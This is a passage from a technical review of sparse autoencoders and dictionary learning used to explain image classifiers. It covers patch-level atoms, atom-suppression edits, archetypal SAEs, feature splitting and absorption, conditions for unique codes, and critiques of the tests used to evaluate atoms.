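Each patch has its own code, so an atom's 196 coefficients form a coarse map of where it is active. CRAFT needed implicit differentiation to make such a map, but here the codes provide it directly. PatchSAE, the method of Lim and colleagues, uses this map as a mask to darken the parts of the picture where the atom is inactive. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one atom was active on the hen in both, while other atoms were active on a yellow area in one and a net in the other. Another atom responded to the printed word "MILK".

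The map shows where the network stores information, which may not be where the information came from, because self-attention can move evidence from one patch to another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an atom they named "despair". In one photograph it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but tracing its coefficient back to the pixels led to spilled pills. The atom needed both the pills and a frowning face. Another atom seemed to represent an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose.

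Han and colleagues traced the coefficients with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. To check the result, they inserted the patches that the tracing ranked highest into a blank image. This restored the atom's activity faster than inserting the patches where the atom had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 atoms at each layer of a larger CLIP network. Mismatches between the tracing and activity maps were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. They judged the mismatches manually and acknowledge that this is subjective.

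The choice of layer also affects what the atoms describe. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied the PatchSAE recipe to a 24-layer CLIP network and found colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes near the end. The middle layers are probably best for finding parts such as heels and sleeves, but an atom's effect on the class score is easiest to calculate in the layers nearest the output.

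### Landing gear, windows and struts

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to an aircraft classifier. The classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, is a convolutional network, not a transformer, but its last stage also produces a list of 768 numbers for each position on a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma trained the network to sort 10,000 photographs into 70 families, such as the Boeing 737 and the Dash 8, and it classified 92.2% of the test pictures correctly.

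The SAE had 8,192 code entries. Its loss averages both terms over their entries:

$$\frac{1}{768}\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \frac{0.01}{8192}\|h\|_1 .$$

Multiplying by 768 gives the usual form with $\lambda \approx 0.0009$. The reconstruction explained 99.78% of the variance on test pictures. With a fit this close, it is unclear how sparse the codes were, because Sharma doesn't report how many atoms a typical position used. Sharma also doesn't mention the bound on the atoms' length that the L1 penalty needs.

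Sharma named the atoms by looking at the 50 test patches that activated each one most. Several atoms showed recognizable parts, but none showed a single clean part in every patch. The landing-gear atoms, for instance, also responded to nearby engines. Sharma chose eight readable and varied atoms from the 100 most strongly activated, and used two tests to see whether they mattered to the classifier. One test blurred the picture in a 3 by 3 block of the grid around the atom's most active position. The other set the atom's coefficient to zero at all 49 positions and passed the reconstruction on to the rest of the classifier. The table shows how far each change lowered the raw score of the correct class.

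| Main pattern of the atom | Most common family in its top 50 patches | Drop after blurring | Drop after removing the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings | A330 (36%) | 5.85 | 0.01 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 (78%) | 4.77 | 0.08 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 (100%) | 4.30 | 0.07 |
| Landing-gear strut | Dash 8 (100%) | 5.64 | 0.15 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream (90%) | 4.22 | 0.04 |
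| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 (98%) | 2.69 | 0.12 |
| Area around wing and engine | Boeing 747 (100%) | 4.63 | 0.24 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 (78%) | 3.93 | 0.07 |

Blurring changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% when Sharma blurred a block around a random position. Removing an atom never changed the prediction. On average, the drop from blurring was about 46 times as large as the drop from removing an atom.

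Sharma concludes that the atoms point to regions that matter, but that the evidence for a decision is spread over many atoms. The second claim is well supported. The first is weaker, because the random blocks used for comparison may contain mostly sky or runway. Blurring part of an aircraft had a larger effect than blurring a random block, but blurring a different part of the aircraft might have had just as large an effect. The two tests also gave very different results for the fairings atom. Blurring its region had the largest effect of the eight, but removing the atom itself had the smallest.

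It is also unclear whether an atom that fires only on the Boeing 737 represents landing gear. Because the atom comes from so late in the network, it could represent the 737 as a whole and be strongest near the wheels. Testing it on close-ups of other aircraft's landing gear would help to settle this. Sharma used one classifier, one SAE and eight hand-picked atoms, and suggests removing groups of related atoms next. If five atoms share the evidence for landing gear, removing one at a time will make each look unimportant.

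### Suppressing an atom in a vision transformer

Passing a reconstruction through the network also loses the residual, so Sharma had to compare each removal with an unedited reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by adding the residual back. They encode the activation, change the chosen coefficients, decode, add the original residual $a - \hat a$, and run the rest of the network. If the edit multiplies the coefficients of a set of atoms $S$ by $\alpha$, the new activation is

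$$a' = a + (\alpha - 1) \sum_{i \in S} h_i v_i .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the atoms' contribution, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and $\alpha = 2$ doubles it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies the same formula to a network that controls a robot.

Stevens and colleagues trained their SAE on the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers, using 100 million patch activations from ImageNet. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to recognize 200 species of bird, with 79.9% accuracy. In one example, the classifier labels a photograph "blue jay". When the user selects the wing, the program displays the most active atoms there, with other pictures that activate them. One of these atoms appears to stand for blue feathers, and suppressing it changes the label to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing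 an atom for a black necklace changes the label "Canada warbler" to "Wilson's warbler", a species with no necklace, and suppressing an atom for yellow feathers changes "tropical kingbird" to "gray kingbird".

These are some of the clearest explanations in the literature because they name a part or a marking and show what the classifier predicts without it, but they are single examples. Stevens and colleagues say that SAEs can manipulate features reliably, yet they report no success rate across many birds and no comparison with suppressing other atoms. The comparison matters because Clark's nutcracker may already have been the classifier's second-ranked class, in which case almost any disturbance could have produced the same prediction.

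They also edited DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, and used a linear readout to label each patch. Suppressing a "sand" atom in every patch changed the labels of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other patches nearly unchanged. This is better evidence that the edit is specific, because the other patches are a control within the same picture. Suppressing an atom for cars also removed a van, so that atom is broader than its name.

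Lim and colleagues measured the effect across ImageNet. For each class, they found the atoms active on the most patches in its training images, then ran CLIP on reconstructions that used either only those atoms or all the others. CLIP's accuracy was 68.25% on the original activations, 64.82% on reconstructions with all the atoms, and 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, with none. Removing a class's top atoms greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the same number of random atoms or atoms common to all classes made little difference.

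The removal result is good evidence that these atoms influence the decision as a group. Keeping only the top atoms is a less convincing test because the atoms are apparently chosen using the picture's true class. A picture of a hen therefore retains only what is typical of hens, which strongly biases the classifier toward the correct class. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) nevertheless compares SAEs by accuracy with the top 1, 5, 10 or 50 atoms. Where using more atoms did not raise accuracy, the paper credits the SAE with removing noise, but choosing atoms by true class could have the same effect.

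Lim and colleagues also show that two classifiers can have nearly the same codes and give different answers. They studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned inputs without changing its weights. On half of the classes in a set of flower photographs, this raised accuracy from 56% to 88%. An average of 10.8 atoms per class ranked among the most active both before and after adaptation, and almost no new ones entered that group. The adaptation mainly changed how the network connected the atoms to the classes. A user who saw only the most active atoms would have had the same explanation for the right and the wrong answers.

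### Two training runs, two dictionaries

An explanation in terms of atoms also depends on which dictionary training happens to produce. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same SAE four times, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the atoms one to one in the way that maximized the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical dictionaries.

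For top-k SAEs on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs was only 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the atoms survive and half are new. The average alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same if every atom had turned by about 57 degrees. Either way, the explanations can change between runs. For "rabbit", the second most important atom in one run had no close counterpart in another (similarity 0.58).

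Their remedy restricts where atoms can lie. In an *archetypal* SAE, each atom must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 .$$

The points $c_j$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights and the encoder. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with $(4, 1)$ for heels, $(1, 4)$ for shafts, and a mixture of the two for everything else. Without the restriction, the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can reconstruct every activation with non-negative coefficients, and so can $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 5)$. NMF was ambiguous for the same reason, because its cone could be widened. If the atoms must be averages of activations, only the heel $(4, 1)$ and the shaft $(1, 4)$ can reconstruct every activation.

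Giving each of the hundreds of millions of activations its own weight would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues use K-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centres. Because each centre is an average, the most extreme activations disappear, and the SAE can no longer reach them. A *relaxed* version, RA-SAE, compensates by adding a small free correction, limited in length, to each atom.

The next table compares the methods on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and codes that were 90% zeros. JumpReLU is an SAE that learns a separate threshold for each atom. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the atoms, which DINOv2's activations require. Convex NMF builds its atoms from data points.

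| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE is as stable as the older methods and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than the top-k SAE. If this holds for other networks, there is little reason to use an unstable dictionary. However, some of the agreement between runs may come from how the atoms are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the K-means centres, in a fixed order. If the four runs used the same list of centres, they started from the same atoms, while ordinary SAEs start from different random ones.

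Fel and colleagues use two further tests of whether the atoms are the right ones. The first takes the direction in activation space that the classifier uses for each class and finds the most similar atom. For a ResNet with the largest dictionary, the average similarity was 0.62 for RA-SAE and 0.31 for the top-k SAE. This shows that RA-SAE's atoms are closer to directions the classifier uses. But the direction for "boot" represents the whole object, so a dictionary with excellent atoms for parts such as heels and soles could score badly.

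In the second test, they made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from collections of 9 to 20, and checked whether some atom was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and the top-k SAE 81%. The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because in a collection of 20 objects, an atom that is never active is right 80% of the time.

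RA-SAE also produced separate atoms for rabbits' ears, faces and paws, which the top-k SAE distinguished less well. Another atom was active on barbers but not on their customers.

### One concept in several atoms

Even a stable dictionary may not have one atom per part. In *feature splitting*, several atoms each cover some cases of one concept. The aircraft dictionary seems to split windows this way, with one atom for those of business jets and another for those of airliners, and it may have no atom for windows in general. Explanations of a Gulfstream and a Boeing 737 would then appear to have nothing in common, even if the classifier used the windows in the same way.

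*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general atom exists but is inactive in cases that a more specific atom covers. Suppose the activation for a dalmatian is $d + s$, where $d$ is the direction for "dog" and $s$ the direction for "spots", both of length one and at right angles. Using a separate atom for each adds 2 to the L1 penalty. A single "dalmatian" atom, $(d+s)/\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41. Training therefore favours the dalmatian atom, and the dog atom is inactive on dalmatians. A user who checked the dog atom would conclude that the network had not detected a dog. This is the same problem as storing the whole T as an atom, except that the dog atom still appears to work on every other breed.

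Neither failure shows up in the reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several.

### Checking the atoms against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared atoms with human labels for photographs in two datasets. CUB has labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped belly, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 atoms on CLIP and DINOv2, using only the class token's activation for each picture. They therefore did not test whether patch-level atoms are active in the right place.

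The comparison uses only whether an atom is active, not the size of its coefficient. For each attribute, an atom's *precision* $P$ is the share of pictures in which it is active that have the attribute, and its *recall* $R$ is the share of pictures with the attribute in which it is active. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$ and equals 1 for a perfect match.

To allow for splitting, Klotz and colleagues adapt matching pursuit to yes-or-no data. They choose the atom that best matches the attribute, set aside the pictures it accounts for, choose another atom for the rest, and stop when the combined score no longer improves. The combination counts as active if any of its atoms is. Suppose pictures 1 to 4 show striped bellies. One atom is active on pictures 1 and 2 and scores 0.67. Another is active on 3, 4 and 5 and scores 0.57. Together they cover all four pictures, wrongly include picture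 5, and score 0.89.

This works when the atoms cover different cases, such as fine and broad stripes. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with another kind of split, in which one atom responds to stripes and another to the belly. To detect a striped belly, the combination should be active only when both atoms are, because counting either one would include striped wings and plain bellies.

A match may still be accidental. An atom matched to "striped" might respond to reeds, for example, if birds with striped bellies tend to sit in them. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds with one changed attribute and 2,534 scenes with one kind of object removed. If a bird's belly changes from plain to striped, the atoms matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off, while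 an atom that responds to reeds would not change. The *TAPAScore* is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. Its maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where objects only disappear.

Combinations of atoms matched the labels better than single atoms for every type of SAE. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 atoms per attribute, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer. The matches were still far from complete. With up to ten atoms per object, one type of SAE on COCO scored 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 atoms and 0.40 with 2,048, after subtracting an untrained SAE's score. On birds, all the SAEs scored well below a linear classifier trained directly on the activations for each attribute, so the activations evidently contain much more information about these attributes than the individual atoms recover.

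The examples show several reasons for the mismatch:

- The atoms matched to "orange upperparts" found orange birds, but in most of the pictures the orange was on the underside.
- The atom matched to "sports ball" found tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.
- For "purple underparts", which are rare, none of the top pictures was right.
- For "striped breast", the top pictures did show stripes, and some of the human labels were wrong.

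So a low score can reflect poor labels as well as poor atoms. Klotz and colleagues also checked the atoms matched to attributes that an edit should have left unchanged, and found that these switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but 21% is high for an explanation that depends on whether an atom is present. Some of these changes may come from the image generator, since the researchers estimate that about 10% of the bird pairs that passed automatic checking were still faulty.

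Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For top-k SAEs on CLIP's bird activations, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 atoms, while the TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 atoms. PatchSAE's had twelve times as many, but it was trained on every patch of more than a million pictures. On the much smaller bird collection, the reconstruction error of two types of SAE rose as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With more training pictures, a dictionary might therefore grow larger before its atoms stop responding to the right changes.

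## What the explanations assume and how they fail

The table below compares the cases by where the atoms came from and how researchers judged which of them mattered.

| Case | Dictionary learned from | Access to the classifier's internals | Measure of influence | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (NMF) | Pixels | No classifier involved | None | Appearance of the atoms; recovery of known parts in artificial images |
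| Digits and clothing (Explanation Maximization) | Pixels | Not in principle, though the gradient steps may need it | Size of the coefficient | Distances between atoms; examples judged by eye |
| Facial expressions (MLFR) | Pixels | Yes | Relevance traced back from the score | Fall in the score when noise replaces an atom's region |
| Classifiers that use the code | Pixels, or a list of phrases | Yes, by design | Coefficient times readout weight | Mostly accuracy |
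| ImageNet photographs (CRAFT) | Activations, one class at a time | Yes | Sobol index | Removing and restoring atoms; people's predictions of the classifier's answers |
| Vision transformers (SAEs) | Patch activations, all classes together | Yes | Change in the output when a coefficient changes | Removing atoms; agreement between training runs; agreement with human labels |

Atoms further down the table match the classifier's computation more closely but are harder to interpret. The explanations also depend on the image's sparse code, and an image can have more than one good code.

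### One picture, two codes

The usual guarantee that a code is unique relies on the *spark* of the dictionary. This is the smallest number of atoms that can cancel out, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, gives a blank picture. Suppose two different codes with at most $k$ atoms each produced the same picture. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that cancels. A code with $k$ atoms is therefore the only one of its size or smaller if

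$$\text{spark}(V) > 2k ,$$

which is the condition that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives for sparse codes in general.

On the 3 by 3 grid, the only way to make the atoms cancel is to add all three rows and subtract all three columns in equal amounts. This takes six atoms, so the spark is 6, and any code with fewer than three atoms is the unique sparsest code for its image. This includes the T's code, which has two.

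An image can have two equally sparse codes that lead to different explanations. Take a 3×3 image in which every pixel is 1, and a dictionary whose atoms are the three rows, $r_1, r_2, r_3$, and the three columns, $c_1, c_2, c_3$. The image equals both $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$ and $c_1 + c_2 + c_3$. Suppose a classifier adds up the top row, which gives a score of 3. With the first code, $r_1$ contributes all 3 and the other rows contribute nothing. With the second, each column contributes 1. The first explanation attributes the decision to one horizontal bar, and the second attributes it equally to three vertical bars. Each is correct about what happens if its own atoms are removed, but a user who took either as the only possible set of parts behind the decision would be misled.

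An L1 penalty favors neither code, because the coefficients of each add up to 3, as do those of any mixture of the two. Matching pursuit starts with a six-way tie, so its answer depends on the order in which the computer stores the atoms. It selects the rows if the top row is made 1% brighter and the columns if the left column is, so a change too small to notice can replace the entire explanation.

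Computing the spark of a large dictionary means checking a huge number of combinations. *Mutual coherence*, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute because it is just the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. A code is unique if it uses

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

atoms. This guarantee is weaker. A row and a column share one of their three pixels, so $\mu = \tfrac13$ and the formula covers only codes with one atom. It says nothing about the T, which the spark shows to be safe.

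Shifted copies of a pattern are especially troublesome. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) describes a test on artificial signals built from ten wave patterns placed at varying positions. The coherence was 0.31 between different patterns but 0.98 between shifted copies of the same one, which lowers the limit on active atoms from about 2.1 to 1.01. Learned patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones when few atoms were active in the same stretch of signal, but 0.56 when about five were. Olshausen and Field's dictionary of edges also contained many shifted copies.

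Coherence can guarantee little for the large dictionaries of vision transformers. Among 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.036 (the Welch bound). The coherence formula then covers at most 14 active atoms, while some SAEs for CLIP use 64 per patch. The spark condition can cover more, since atoms in general position would have a spark of 769. But both conditions concern exact reconstructions, and many more codes are possible when the residual can be as large as the one the CLIP SAEs leave.

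Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two encoders can share a fixed dictionary and reconstruct inputs equally well, yet activate different atoms on some of them. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder that uses all the atoms has such a counterpart. Comparing dictionaries between training runs, as the work on archetypal SAEs did, would miss this problem.

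Their remedy builds on the *restricted isometry property*, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|h\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Vh\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|h\|_2^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $h$ and some $\delta$ below 1. In words, a sizeable code must give a sizeable picture. The flat image shows why this matters: the difference between its two codes has six non-zero entries but gives a blank picture, which violates the left-hand inequality.

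Checking every combination of atoms would again be impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for the atoms that appear in the codes of any two real inputs. If each picture on the grid contains at most one row and one column, any two pictures together use at most two rows and two columns. With atoms of length one, $\|Vh\|_2^2$ then stays between one third and five thirds of $\|h\|_2^2$, so two different codes cannot give the same picture. The flat image is not a counterexample because it never occurs under this assumption.

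They prove that codes are nearly unique under this weaker condition and find that the dictionaries learned by their modified SAEs approximately satisfy it. One modification allows negative coefficients, because ordinary SAEs often store a direction and its opposite as two atoms. The result answers the objection well for pictures like those in the training data, but less well for the unusual pictures that people may most want explained. Negative coefficients also bring back the difficulty of interpreting subtraction.

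### When learned atoms match the true ones

The quality of a code depends on its dictionary, even when the code is unique, and SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different atoms. Much recent theory assumes that activations are sparse sums of some true atoms and analyzes when training will find them.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives conditions on the classifier's own layer for recovering the underlying features. If the layer has enough neurons for these features, training the network to predict labels determines them up to a linear transformation. Sparsity and a spark condition then allow sparse coding to separate them. With too few neurons, recovery generally fails.

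*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true atoms are an optimal solution for an SAE if almost every input contains only one atom, the SAE is wide enough, and no two atoms point in similar directions. A photograph of a boot does not fit the first condition because it shows the heel, shaft and sole together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) removes the need to know how many features there are, but it still requires a limit on how many appear in each input and at least as many inputs as features.

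Without assumptions of this kind, activations alone cannot determine the atoms. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example with two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, that occur equally often. In one account, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces $u$ while the other always produces $v$. In another account, one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two cases out of three and $v$ in the rest, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both accounts predict the same activations, but when $v$ occurs, the concept is certain under the first account, whereas the two concepts are equally likely under the second.

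The most optimistic results come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the true atoms appear in every combination up to some size, much as Donoho and Stodden did for the limbs of the swimmer. Under this assumption, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many atoms for some inputs. They compare this to a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for both. To describe a tree by itself, the person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk".

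They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should learn the most common ones first, so many atoms in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 matched an atom in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. These results are substantial evidence against the claim that learned atoms are arbitrary, although matched atoms can be as much as 46 degrees apart and there is no equivalent result for images.

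The assumption that atoms combine freely fits parts of objects poorly, because a part such as a heel seldom appears without a shoe. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, in dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another atom is. If a network has one direction for "shoe" and another for "heel", and heels occur only on shoes, the best dictionary will not contain both as separate atoms. It will tend to have one atom for shoes with heels and another for shoes without.

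A missing heel atom may therefore come from the method and be weak evidence of what the network represents. Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary keeps refining the categories until each direction found in the data has its own atom, which amounts to storing every T whole. The conditions for an optimal dictionary can also be used to check SAEs. Real SAEs passed this check on their training data but failed more often the more the data differed from it.

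Peng and colleagues nevertheless expect broad and narrow atoms to appear together in large dictionaries. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two theories enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty is lower for the single dalmatian atom than for "dog" plus "spots", whereas a limit on the number of active atoms allows either code without extra penalty as long as it stays within the limit. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, some broad atoms vanished from medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest, but this effect disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more atoms per input. Splitting may therefore result partly from choosing the wrong limit on active atoms.

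### Choosing the wrong number of active atoms

Suppose a dictionary can have two atoms but each code can use only one. Half of the pictures show a heel alone, and half show a heel and a shaft. The heel and shaft patterns each have length one and are at right angles. The correct atoms, "heel" and "shaft", leave a squared error of 1 on every picture that shows both parts, while the atoms "heel" and "heel with shaft" leave no error on any picture. Minimizing the error therefore produces the wrong dictionary, because the limit of one atom per code is too low.

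Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens in SAEs more generally. They made artificial activations from 50 known atoms, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE set to use 11 atoms recovered the true ones. An SAE set to use only 5 learned mixtures of atoms that tended to occur together. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 that the true atoms gave under the same limit. They also prove that the true atoms are not even a local minimum when the limit is too low, so training moves away from them wherever it starts.

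Small errors in the limit also matter. In a simpler test with five atoms, two of them active on average, lowering the limit to 1.8 was enough to mix one atom into the other four. When that atom tended to be absent while the others were present, the other four acquired a negative amount of it. An atom for "sleeve" might therefore contain some negative "heel", only because shirts and shoes rarely appear in the same picture.

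Too high a limit also produced mixed atoms, but many of the other atoms were still correct. Lowering the limit during training fixed the problem, whereas an SAE that started with too low a limit did not fully recover when the limit was raised. Starting with a high limit therefore seems safer when the right value is uncertain.

To find the right limit on active atoms, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Mixed atoms have components in common, so they point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true number of active atoms. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, individual atoms were also best at detecting known concepts at the number chosen this way. The results suggested that most commonly used SAEs have too few active atoms.

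They did not test vision models. Images pose an extra difficulty because a top-k SAE keeps about the same number of atoms for a patch of clear sky as for one full of buckles and laces, and the same limit is unlikely to suit both.

### A small residual can carry the decision

Even with the right atoms, a reconstruction leaves out part of the original picture or activations. The *substitution test* checks whether the classifier used the missing part by replacing the original with the reconstruction, running the rest of the classifier, and comparing the outputs.

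A reconstruction can have a small error and still omit what the classifier relies on. Suppose the T also has a faint spot of brightness 0.2 in its bottom left corner. With two atoms allowed, the code is still 3 for the top row and 1 for the middle column, because neither atom includes that corner. The residual is the spot alone, which accounts for about 0.1% of the picture's squared brightness. If the classifier gives the class "marked" a probability of $\sigma(40x - 4)$, where $x$ is the value of the corner pixel, the probability is 0.98 for the picture and 0.02 for the reconstruction. An explanation of "marked" in terms of the bar and the stem would therefore be wrong.

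Real classifiers can also be this sensitive, as the attacks on Bakiskan and colleagues' ordinary network showed. A small residual therefore doesn't guarantee that the class probabilities stay the same.

The penalty that Bhusal and colleagues added to NMF in FACE limits the change directly. It is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sets of class probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after substitution, a standard inequality gives

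$$\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

For example, a divergence of 0.02 means the differences add up to at most 0.2 and no class's probability changes by more than 0.1.

The bound holds only for pictures on which someone has measured the divergence. An average over many classes can also hide poor results in one of them, such as "train", where the classifier no longer gave the right label to most of CRAFT's reconstructions. A user therefore needs the result for the picture being explained.

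### Removing an atom can create an unfamiliar input

Researchers usually measure an atom's influence by removing it and recording how far the classifier's score falls. The removal may produce an input unlike any in the training data, so the classifier's response may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary pictures.

Suppose two classifiers are trained only on the T, $3r_1 + 1c_2$, and the upside-down T, $1r_3 + 2c_2$. Classifier A returns the value of the top left pixel. Classifier B does too, unless the centre pixel is black, in which case it returns 0. Both return 3 for the T and 0 for the upside-down T, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the stem is removed from the T, A still returns 3, but B returns 0. By the removal test, the stem is essential to B, although it does not help B tell the two training pictures apart.

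Several of the tests in the table have this weakness, including the perturbation curves for facial expressions. Bhusal and colleagues' insertion test starts with a blank representation, which no photograph produces, and adds atoms back one at a time. The deletion test ends with the same blank representation.

One remedy is to swap coefficients instead of setting them to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for language models that puts some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. For the T, one could replace the stem's weight of 1 with the weight of 2 from the upside-down T. Both classifiers would still return 3. Each part would then have a value that occurs in real pictures, though the combination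 may still be new.

Another check is to compare each removal with removing random atoms, as Lim et al. and Visser et al. did. If the score fell only because the altered input was unfamiliar, random removals should lower it too. For a fair comparison, the random atoms should contribute about as much to the input as the atoms being tested, since deleting a nearly inactive atom barely changes the input.

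Another option is to edit the photograph and encode it again, as Klotz and colleagues did with an image generator. The edited picture can look natural, but the generator may change more than the intended part. For heatmaps, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 the more drastic step of retraining the classifier on pictures with the supposedly important pixels removed. Pictures with missing pixels then resemble the training data, but the test measures a different classifier from the one being explained.

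A defender of simple removal could reply that a network's response to an odd input is still a fact about that network. Odd inputs are also only a minor concern at the last layer before the class scores, where removing an atom lowers the raw score by exactly that atom's contribution. They are a much more serious problem in earlier layers, where later calculations can respond to the atom's absence.

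### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

A dictionary can do well on many of these tests without containing the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues first showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known atoms in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the atoms were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the atoms. The fourth, the top-k SAE, found 99.9% of them.

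When some atoms were much more common than others, which is more realistic, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE found 43% of the atoms, and the others found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the atoms they found were common, which is a problem for explaining unusual decisions, since these may well depend on a rare part.

They then trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions in which some components stayed random. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma. Concept detection is how accurately the best single atom predicts a label, such as a review's sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing is the test with Paris and Tokyo.

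| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The atoms kept close to their random start were also almost as easy to describe in words as the fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. But "close" here means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, and an atom at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, so this dictionary is not random in the usual sense. The version with fixed atoms is a cleaner test, and it did much worse at reconstruction and editing. It came close to the fully trained version only in concept detection, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands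 of atoms is bound to contain some that match a concept by chance.

Across both models, full training was significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons for concept detection and editing. Trained dictionaries therefore beat random ones, but by less than you would expect from their high scores. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and suggest training the random versions alongside any new method.

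In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the atoms from the random copies were about as easy to describe in words as those from the trained models, possibly because text already consists of sparse pieces, such as individual words, and a random network preserves much of that structure.

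The scores don't capture some differences between the trained and random networks. In later layers of the trained networks, atoms responded to a wider range of words, while atoms in the random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also note that earlier studies of chess-playing models and very small language models found a clear gap between trained and random networks.

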